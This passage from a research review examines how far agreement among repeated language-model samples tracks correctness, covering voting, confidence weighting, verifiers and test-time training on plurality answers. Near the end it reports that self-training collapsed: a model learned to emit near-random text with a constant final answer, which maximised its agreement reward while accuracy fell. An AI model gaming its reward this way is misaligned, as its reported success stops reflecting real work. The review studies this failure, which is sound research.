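Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 pairs of riddles. They asked each question ten times at temperature 1, with extended reasoning off. The models averaged 84.9 percent accuracy on the original riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5 percent compared with 50.5 percent on the originals. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the least.

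Another test checked for memorization by giving each model the first 40 percent of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory contributed to the errors, because general ability or an easy topic would have helped with both versions.

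Looking for a trick that wasn't there accounted for 90.8 percent of the errors on altered riddles. A model could invent a different trick each time, so these errors were not necessarily the original solution.

A model can have an accuracy of about 50 percent with very different levels of agreement among its samples. It might answer each altered riddle correctly in five of ten samples, and agreement would then be low or moderate. Or it might answer half the riddles correctly every time and repeat a single wrong answer to each of the others. Agreement would then be 1 on every riddle, and half the unanimous answers would be wrong. Fascendini and colleagues report average accuracy, which is the same in both cases and so does not show amplification. They have published their data, so other researchers could count the answers to each riddle.

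### Repeated answers and votes on altered questions

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) inserted an irrelevant passage into questions from a graduate economics exam, collected answers in five waves, and scored how often each model gave the same final answer. The passage lowered this consistency score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. The paper concludes that models without reasoning more often repeated the same answer after being diverted by the passage, while reasoning models' answers became less consistent.

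Agreement moved in the right direction for one group and the wrong direction for the other, but both changes are small. This result is consistent with the earlier finding that turning reasoning on made Qwen3's wrong answers match more often, because that experiment compared wrong answers with reasoning on and off, whereas this one compared all answers with and without a distraction. The exam also shows that stable answers aren't necessarily accurate. The passage changed Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy less than any other model's, but only because its answers hardly changed, and its accuracy was average.

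Voting appears to lower scores far more in *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests whether models can check the steps of a mathematical solution. On altered items, voting lowered the score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 76.3 to 32.0 percent for one question and from 54.1 to 31.1 percent for another. The paper attributes such drops to the model consistently applying a wrong rule, which voting reinforces.

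Amplification alone cannot explain the first drop. A vote can be wrong only if at least half of its samples are wrong, so its error rate can be at most twice that of a single sample. If single samples are wrong 23.7 percent of the time, the vote must be right at least 52.6 percent of the time. Unless the reported 32 percent is not plain accuracy, something else must have differed between the two conditions, such as the temperature, the prompt or the handling of unreadable answers. The second drop is within the limit, so amplification could explain it. Voting worked better after a model was fine-tuned on the task. A fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with voting had the best score for locating errors in altered items, 81.7 percent.

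Repeated answers to an altered problem can also agree for reasons other than memory. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that each had several valid solutions, including the original one. Three open models received 32 requests for each of 48 variants. If they had memorized the puzzles, they should have favored the original solution, but for all three, its share of the valid answers was within 0.6 percentage points of what the paper's model of search procedures predicted. The confidence intervals extend about five or six points either way, so the results rule out a strong preference for the original solution but not a weak one.

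The models nevertheless had strong shared preferences. In 119 of 144 comparisons, two models had the same default solution to a puzzle. The original solution accounted for 33 percent of these matches, compared with the 42 percent expected from random choice. The paper traces the defaults to the order in which models search for a solution. The researchers don't know whether the models saw the puzzles in training, so this null result may not apply to famous riddles. But it does show that even different models can agree on a new problem because they share a habit.

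### Rare subjects

A model that doesn't know a rare fact should ideally give scattered answers when sampled repeatedly. The SimpleQA results for o1-preview are favorable because the frequency of its answers closely matched their accuracy, and many of the questions were about obscure facts. However, the questions were chosen for their difficulty, not for how rarely their subjects appear in text.

Agreement can also stay high when a question about a rare subject has a common default answer. A model asked for the birthplace of a little-known Australian politician might answer "Sydney" in 80 of 100 samples just because many Australians were born there. The agreement would then reflect only how common the answer is.

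*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found this kind of preference in multiple-choice questions. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, but accuracy fell from 45 percent for the least popular choices to 3 percent for the most popular. When "none of the above" was correct, models chose it 11 percent of the time and chose the most popular name 34 percent of the time. Random guessing on an ordinary test would score far above 3 percent, so most of the popular options were probably included as wrong answers, and the size of the fall depends on how the researchers built the test. The flat confidence is more informative, because it means the fall could not be predicted from the confidence scores.

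Other confidence scores can't replace agreement between samples here. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) studies overconfidence and popularity using the average probability of an answer's tokens. Suppose a name has four tokens, the first with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.99 each. The average is 0.84, but the model will produce the name in only about 39 percent of samples. An answer can therefore score high on this measure even when repeated samples would disagree widely.

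*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) identifies answers with agreement among samples above 0.8 that score poorly on neighborhood consistency, a measure of how well the model's belief holds up across related questions. These fragile answers tended to concern less popular subjects. On a ten-point scale, median popularity was about 4 for the fragile group and 7 for the robust group. The popularity scores came from another model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from counts of how often a subject appears in training text. The result shows that agreement can be high on obscure facts, but it doesn't show how often such answers are wrong, because fragile answers can also be right.

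A more direct test would group questions by how often a large collection of text mentions their subject, then compare agreement among samples with accuracy in each group. It would also need to record how common each wrong answer is, to distinguish errors due to missing knowledge of the subject from errors due to a bias toward popular answers.

### Facts and events after the cutoff

The studies of altered problems and rare facts don't test questions whose answers depend on events after the training cutoff. We can still infer what to expect from repeated sampling on such questions, and it depends on whether the question had an answer before the cutoff.

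Suppose a country elected a new president after a model's training cutoff. The old president's name may appear thousands of times in the training text, and the model may give that name in 98 of 100 samples when asked who holds the office. The answer was right when the text was written, and nothing in the samples shows that it is now out of date. A question about who won a tournament held after the cutoff has no old answer to repeat, so the model may spread its answers over several strong teams. Low agreement is appropriate in that case. A test that averages agreement over both kinds of question could miss the high agreement on outdated answers.

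Forecasts add another difficulty, because a good answer may be a probability. As with the anchored estimates, averaging repeated forecasts removes the variation between them but not a shared bias. If the right probability of an interest-rate cut is 60 percent and a model's forecasts average 80 percent, a hundred more forecasts will still average about 80 percent.

A hundred forecasts of one election can be tested against only one result, so checking calibration requires many events. The researcher must also check that the outcomes weren't in the training text or in any search results the model could read. Filbry and colleagues found contradictory forecasts by comparing forecasts with one another, not with outcomes, so their test doesn't measure how accurate repeated forecasts are.

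### Moving a confidence measure to new data

Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* also tested confidence measures on new benchmarks and new models. "In domain" means MATH-500, the benchmark used to fit the measures, and "out of domain" means the other four benchmarks. Plain agreement needs no fitting, so in its case the comparison is between benchmarks.

Agreement separated right from wrong answers less well on the other four benchmarks for seven of the eight models. Its AUROC was lower by 0.09 to 0.17. The exception was Olmo-3-Think 32B, where it rose by 0.007. (Another table in the paper implies somewhat smaller drops for the Qwen3 models, but in the same direction.)

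These drops are hard to interpret because the answer format also changes. MATH-500 has open-ended answers, but 498 of the other 671 questions come from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit how well any confidence score can perform, and wrong answers match more often because the options are fixed.

Lucky guesses can't explain all of the drop in AUROC from MATH-500 to MMLU-Pro. The Qwen3 models scored 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 but 0.72 to 0.87 on MMLU-Pro, where lucky guesses would only limit AUROC to about 0.98 or 0.99. The rest of the drop could come from samples that agree on a wrong answer, or from differences in subject or difficulty. Comparing MATH-500 only with AIME and AMC, which are also open-ended, would remove the effect of format, but not of difficulty.

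Althoubi also fitted a calibrator, a formula that combines agreement with five other signals, such as the length of the output, to estimate whether an answer is right. He fitted it on one family of models and tested it on another, using the four benchmarks outside the fitting set. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

| Fitted on | Tested on Gemma 3 | Tested on Olmo 3 | Tested on Qwen3 |
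|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.148 | 0.343 | 0.142 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.264 | 0.097 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189 | 0.097 | 0.099 |

The calibrator fitted on Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo 3, the worst of the six transfers between families. Olmo 3's own calibrator had an ECE of 0.097, and the Qwen3 calibrator worked equally well on Olmo 3. A calibrator can therefore work on a different model family, but a user needs labeled answers from the new model to know whether it will.

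The calibrator's ranking of answers transferred better than its probability estimates. The Gemma 3 calibrator ranked Olmo 3's answers nearly as well as Olmo 3's own calibrator did, with an AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.870. Suppose a calibrator gives some answers a 0.9 chance of being right and others 0.5, but on a new model the true figures are 0.6 and 0.2. The better answers still rank higher, but every estimate is 0.3 too high. Someone who wants to check the least certain answers first can still use the scores, but someone who accepts every answer above 0.8 will accept many more errors than expected.

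The added signals didn't improve the ranking on new benchmarks either. On the other four benchmarks, calibrators fitted on each model's own MATH-500 answers had an average AUROC 0.0003 lower than plain agreement.

Tan and colleagues ran a similar test with classifiers that detect errors from a model's internal activations. They trained a classifier on TriviaQA or SciQ and tested it on the same dataset or the other one. Switching datasets lowered the average AUROC across four models from 0.91 to 0.89 for inconsistent errors, but from 0.81 to 0.75 for self-consistent errors, the kind that repeated sampling misses.

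## Using agreement to weight, override or train

Besides returning the most common answer, a system that collects repeated answers can give some votes more weight, draw extra samples only when the first few disagree, replace the winning answer, or train the model to give the winning answer more often. Most of these methods run without an answer key, so they are as vulnerable to systematic errors as a plain vote.

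### Weighting votes by confidence

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, let the model's assessment of each response count in the vote. The model first answers a question several times. In the most successful version, a short prompt after each response then asks the model whether that response is correct, and the probability it gives to "correct" becomes the confidence score cᵢ of response i. The method turns the scores into weights,

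wᵢ = e^(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(cⱼ/T)

and returns the answer with the largest total weight. T is a setting of the voting rule, separate from the sampling temperature. With a very large T, all responses get equal weight and the result is a plain vote. With a very small T, the most confident response decides alone.

Weighting responses by the model's own ratings could correct a systematic error, which extra samples can't do. With many samples, the winner is the answer with the highest product of probability and average weight. If a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer 40 percent, the right answer wins only if its responses have more than 1.5 times the average weight of the wrong ones.

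With ten samples per question, weighting raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percent relative to plain voting. For a vote that is right 70 percent of the time, that is less than one percentage point. The headline result, a 46 percent reduction in samples, sounds larger. Plain voting needed an average of 18.6 samples to match the weighted vote over ten, because accuracy rises so slowly after the first few votes that matching even a small gain takes many more samples.

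Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. Six of the methods used a single signal, such as the length of the response, and the seventh combined all six. After a correction for running so many tests, no method beat plain voting in any combination.

| | Taubenfeld and colleagues | Althoubi |
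|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral) | Eight newer open models, four of them reasoning |
| Samples per vote | 5 or 10 | 8 |
| Questions per model | About 17,000 | 1,171 |
| What the test compared | Average over all models and datasets | Each combination separately |
| Result | 1.1 percent relative gain with 10 samples | No significant gain in any combination |

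These results are compatible, because a separate test of each combination could easily miss a gain this small. Weighted and plain voting gave the same result in 98.5 percent of Althoubi's 65,576 pairs of question and method. They differed in the other 1,010, an average of fewer than four questions per combination. Even if the weighted vote had been right on all four, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06, which is not significant even before the correction. When the two votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3 percent of the time, which gives it at least 128 more right answers than plain voting overall, or about 0.2 percentage points.

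The smaller gain may also be real. Half of Althoubi's models were reasoning models, which made few errors on MATH-500 for weighting to correct. The signals also differed. One of the six was agreement itself, which only adds weight to the answer that is already ahead, so 40 of the 280 combinations could not beat a plain vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues got their best results by asking the model to check its own response. In Althoubi's study, that signal belonged to the same group as a trained probe, and only one signal from each group was used as a weight, so the null result may not cover the strongest version of the method.

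Some signals can favor wrong answers. In Althoubi's combined formula for Qwen3 8B, a high probability on the answer tokens raised an answer's score with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. For Qwen3 32B, it lowered the score in both modes. A weighting rule tuned on one model could therefore make another model's votes worse.

### Telling rival answers apart

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for weighting votes. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that is right 95 percent of the time on easy questions and 5 percent of the time on hard ones. A score of 0.95 for every response to an easy question and 0.05 for every response to a hard one has no calibration error. But all responses to the same question get the same weight, so the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted one.

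They therefore measured something else. They took every pair of one right and one wrong response to the same question and counted how often the right one had the higher score. The table compares this with the saving in samples from a weighted vote over ten:

| Source of the confidence score | Right response scores higher | Saving in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to "correct" | 62.3% | 46% |
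| Probability of the whole response | 59.0% | 31% |
| Stated rating from 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Stated rating of 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 10% |

The 0-or-1 rating had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the four and was the least useful for voting.

The model's scores seem to reflect the quality of the reasoning. Two doctoral students read 90 responses without knowing the scores or the right answers. They found signs of weak reasoning, such as missing calculations, in 67 percent of low-scoring responses and 33 percent of high-scoring ones. Still, 62 percent is not far above chance. It is also an average over all questions that had both right and wrong responses, so it doesn't show how well the scores work on questions where the most common answer is wrong.

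Bahuguna looked for a signal in the answer token itself. The audit drew 64 new samples from Qwen2.5 7B on each GPQA-Diamond question and measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the letter the model chose minus that of the most probable other letter. A margin of 10 means the model assigned its chosen letter about 22,000 times the probability of the runner-up.

Across the whole benchmark, 82 percent of right samples and 76 percent of wrong ones had a margin above 10. The gap of 5.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 9.9) shows that the margin contains some information about correctness. Bahuguna then compared right and wrong samples within each question that had both kinds. The average gap was −1.4 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 2.2. The margin helped separate questions the model does well on from those it does badly on, but did not detectably help to choose between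 rival answers to the same question.

The likely reason is that the model has settled on an answer by the time it writes the letter. On 69 questions that Bahuguna held out for this test, samples that disagreed with the plurality answer had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one. A model that reasons its way to B in one sample and to C in the next gives its letter a probability near 1 both times, so any useful difference between the two samples must be in the reasoning. Bahuguna cites a supporting experiment in which researchers cut reasoning chains short and regenerated the rest. Right chains returned to their original answer more often than wrong ones.

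### Deciding when to vote

Since voting lowers accuracy on some questions, a system could try to vote only where it helps. Bahuguna tested two such rules on GPQA-Diamond. The first draws eight samples and returns their plurality answer if at least 75 percent of them agree. Otherwise, it votes over 64 samples. It scored 36.8 percent with Qwen2.5 7B and 31.2 percent with Llama 3 8B, each about 0.1 points below always voting over 64 samples. None of the 22 versions of the rule did meaningfully better than always voting.

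The rule can't do much about systematic errors because both of its branches favor the model's most probable answer. If that answer is wrong, either the first eight samples agree on it or the larger vote selects it. To reduce the harm, a rule would have to detect such questions and take a single sample, which would be right only as often as the model gives the right answer. A perfect rule, which used the answer key to pick the best number of votes for each question, would have scored 48.6 percent with Qwen and 44.0 percent with Llama. Those figures are somewhat too high because the same samples were used to choose the number of votes and to measure the result.

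The second rule draws four samples and measures the model's uncertainty about each token, averaged over the whole response. If the average is low, the rule returns the most common answer among the four. Otherwise, it takes a vote over 64 samples. On the 151 test questions, it matched the accuracy of a single sample for Qwen (31.8 percent) and of the full vote for Llama (30.5 percent). The average covers about 600 tokens, only one of which is the answer, so it mostly reflects how predictable the model's prose is.

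Agreement is more useful for saving samples. The first rule averaged only 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree enough. It used about 20 samples instead of 50 with the same error rate, and 82 percent fewer samples for GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought prompts. Stopping early when the samples agree on a wrong answer does not reduce accuracy, because the full vote would have returned the same answer.

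Ding also tested a rule that passes questions with low agreement to a more expensive model. Its best accuracy was 36 percent, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 40 percent when it answered every question. The rule passed the hardest questions to GPT-4.1, which scored only 33 percent when it answered every question. Such a rule needs a final model that does better on the questions it receives, and agreement among the first model's samples can't measure that.

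### Overriding the vote

A bolder approach replaces the answer that won the vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 competition math problems with three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They started with a vote over 16 responses at temperature 0.6, then collected eight more answers from another source. If at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the winner. They also tried thresholds of six, seven and eight.

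The initial vote was right 78.4 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in 43 percent of cases. A weighted vote, or any other method that only chooses among those responses, could not have fixed the other 57 percent of errors.

The further answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from Python programs it wrote and the researchers ran, or from a different model. The table shows the results per 100 cases with the threshold of five. Some counts are calculated from the paper's override rates and net changes.

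| Source of the eight further answers | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | about 0.7 | near 0 | +0.7 |
| Same model, programs | 2.8 | 0.7 | +2.1 |
| A more accurate model | 9.0 | about 0.4 | +8.6 |
| A less accurate model | about 1.2 | about 2.4 | −1.2 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result, as we would expect when the new samples come from nearly the same answer distribution. In 31 percent of the cases where the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses repeated the wrong answer. In another 60 percent, the responses were too divided to give a clear result, so the model had no stable answer.

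Programs repeated the wrong answer in only 11 percent of cases, although the same model wrote them. Asking for a program changes how the model approaches the problem, and running it removes arithmetic mistakes. In a small follow-up with gpt-oss-20b, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output changed no votes at the same threshold. This suggests that execution matters, but the gain came from only five distinct questions. The main weakness of programs was that many produced no usable answer.

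For programs, raising the threshold from five agreeing answers to six removed all the introduced errors and reduced corrections only from 2.8 to 2.6 per 100 cases. But higher thresholds don't always make overrides more reliable. With a more accurate model as the source, 84 percent of overrides corrected an error when seven answers had to agree, but only 54 percent did when all eight had to. The unanimous overrides covered only five distinct questions, so this drop may be due to chance.

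The 8.6-point gain from a more accurate model also disappears in a fairer comparison. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 69.6 percent alone and 83.6 percent with overrides from Qwen3-30B. But Qwen3-30B scored 84.0 percent with a vote over its own eight answers, so the 16 responses from the weaker model added nothing. The best pair, gpt-oss-20b with overrides from Qwen3-30B, scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B's own 16-sample vote, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to 4.4. Ma and Zhang conclude that a user should try the more accurate model on its own first.

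### Other models as a check

A second model can still help spot errors if it doesn't make the same ones. Tan and colleagues built a detector on this idea. They gave one model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained a small classifier to recognize wrong answers from the verifier's internal activations. The final score combined this classifier's output with that of another trained on the first model's activations.

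Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different ones. The second improvement is more encouraging, since these errors were especially hard to detect on new data. But the method needs labeled answers for training and access to both models' activations, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

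For Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, using a verifier from a different model family helped a little, but using a larger one helped more. The 7B model's own activations gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a Qwen verifier with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836, and a Llama verifier of that size raised it to 0.845. Verifiers with about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 and 0.879, respectively. With the largest Qwen verifier, the best combination gave no weight to the 7B model's activations. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the larger verifier's greater knowledge, in which case a user could ask the larger model the question instead.

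Tan and colleagues chose this design because they had found that models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made a self-consistent error. By contrast, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong (71 percent).

Most of this conflict could come from how the researchers counted. Suppose model A makes 100 self-consistent errors, and model B's most common answer is wrong on 35 of the same questions. B's answer matches A's on 25 of those 35, but B repeats it in every sample on only 10. The first measure counts the 10 unanimous matches out of all 100 questions, which gives 10 percent. The second counts all 25 matches out of the 35 questions both models get wrong, which gives about 71 percent.

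The answer format matters too. Ding used four-option questions, where chance alone would make GPT-4.1's and Sonnet's wrong answers match 38 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues compared answers by meaning on open-ended questions, where accidental matches would be much rarer. Llama 3.1 70B is also far larger than Qwen2.5 14B and may have answered many of the questions correctly.

A user needs to know the chance that an answer is wrong when both models agree on it, and neither measure gives this. Continuing the example, suppose A also gives 600 unanimous right answers, and B agrees with 570 of them. B then agrees with 595 of A's 700 unanimous answers, and 25 of those 595 are wrong. Keeping only the answers B agrees with cuts the error rate from 14 to 4 percent, because B correctly answers most of the questions A gets wrong, even though the models usually make the same mistake when both are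 wrong.

The check is much weaker when both models struggle. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of Ding's 46 shared questions (48 to 63 percent). Ten of its matching answers with Sonnet were wrong, an error rate of 34 to 45 percent. GPT-4.1 alone was wrong on about half of GPQA, so this is only a modest improvement. The sample is also tiny, and a few answer keys may be mistaken.

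Shared errors also occur among newer models that are usually right. According to Bahuguna's summary of *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently wrong on the same financial questions 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Multiplying the two models' error rates would therefore give far too low an estimate of the chance of a shared mistake.

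### Training a model on its own plurality answer

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, instead uses the vote to train the model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, it samples 64 responses and treats the most common answer as correct. A response earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes rewarded responses more likely.

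Suppose that on one question, 60 percent of the samples give a wrong answer W, 30 percent give the right answer, and 10 percent give another wrong answer. Samples that give W get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average reward is 0.6. Samples that give W score 0.4 above the average, so training raises their probability. The others, including the correct ones, score 0.6 below it, so training lowers theirs.

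To see the size of one update, imagine that the model has a single adjustable score z for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities p at temperature 1. The average reward equals the probability of W, and its slope is p_W(1 − p_W) with respect to W's score and −p_a·p_W with respect to the score of any other answer a. With a step size of 1, large for illustration, the scores change by +0.24 for W, −0.18 for R and −0.06 for the third answer. The table compares the result with an update that rewards the right answer instead:

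| Answer | Before | After rewarding the plurality answer | After rewarding the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (wrong) | 60% | 69% | 52% |
| R (right) | 30% | 23% | 38% |
| Other (wrong) | 10% | 8% | 10% |

A second update on the plurality answer raises W to about 76 percent and lowers R to 17 percent. A plain vote over many samples would also have returned W, but it would not have changed the model's answer distribution. Training also makes a single sample less likely to be correct and raises agreement on the wrong answer. If the right answer had started with 60 percent, the same updates would have reinforced it.

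A wrong plurality answer produces fewer wrong rewards when the errors are scattered. In the example, the reward is wrong for nine of every ten samples, because the six that gave W should have earned 0 and the three that gave R should have earned 1. Suppose instead that W has 20 percent of the samples, R has 15 percent, and the rest are spread over many other wrong answers. The plurality answer is still wrong, but the reward is wrong for only 35 percent of the samples, because the other 65 percent correctly earn 0.

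Zuo and colleagues report large gains in math. The table shows the average accuracy of a single sample before and after training on each benchmark, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
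| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

If training on one question had no effect on the others, single samples could at best become as accurate as the original model's vote. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models surpassed this limit. With Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on AMC, both single samples and 16-sample votes became more accurate during training. Training on some questions must therefore have changed the model's most common answer on others from wrong to right.

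TTRL did not help in every case, although its abstract says it "consistently improves performance". Qwen2.5-Math 7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA, and across the six models in the main comparison, GPQA scores changed by only −1.4 to +4.9 points. Low initial accuracy can't be the whole reason, because AIME scores started lower and rose much more. The difference may be partly because wrong answers are more scattered on AIME. In Althoubi's experiment, two wrong samples from Qwen3 8B with reasoning off matched 14 percent of the time on AIME and 65 percent on GPQA. With errors that scattered, a wrong plurality answer on AIME would produce far fewer wrong rewards than one on GPQA. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two benchmarks also differ in subject and format.

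### When training on agreement collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when this kind of training continues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on three sets of math problems, using 32 responses per problem for each vote, and compared it with a version trained on the true answers. They tested both on competition problems outside the training sets.

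Training on the plurality answer raised accuracy to a peak of roughly twice the original model's with every training set. On MATH and older AIME problems, it worked as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition problems, it did equally well at first, but accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. Training on MATH led to the same collapse after more than two passes through the problems.

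The reward rose suddenly just as accuracy fell. The model had learned to write nearly random text and end with the same final answer whatever the problem was, which was an easier way to make its samples agree. If every response to every question is "1", every vote is unanimous and every response earns the full reward, so agreement no longer carries any information about correctness. Training here created a new systematic error across all the questions, whereas in the worked example it strengthens an error the model already tends to make.

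Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This works, but it still requires some labeled data. The agreement score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising as accuracy falls.

Later work has looked for better rewards. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes the collapse to rewards that the model produces from a single view of the data, which trivial solutions can satisfy. It adds a second view of the data and separates the source of the reward from the model being trained. A constant answer could still agree across any number of views, so the separation may matter more for preventing collapse to a constant answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a reward based only on the most common answer discards the rest of the answer distribution,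 including right answers that were less common. Using the full distribution could reduce the penalty on those answers, but the samples still don't show which of them are right.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons why a training vote can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, which is a systematic error, or a different answer may win by chance in a small batch of responses, which is a sampling error. Drawing more responses per question helps only with sampling error.

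Correcting a popular wrong answer requires information that the votes don't contain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop as the worked example, in which such an answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round. It proposes checking answers with an external tool, so that the wrong answer can lose its lead before the model trains on it. Ma and Zhang's experiment with programs suggests that such checks can correct more errors than they introduce, at least in math, where a program can often compute the answer.
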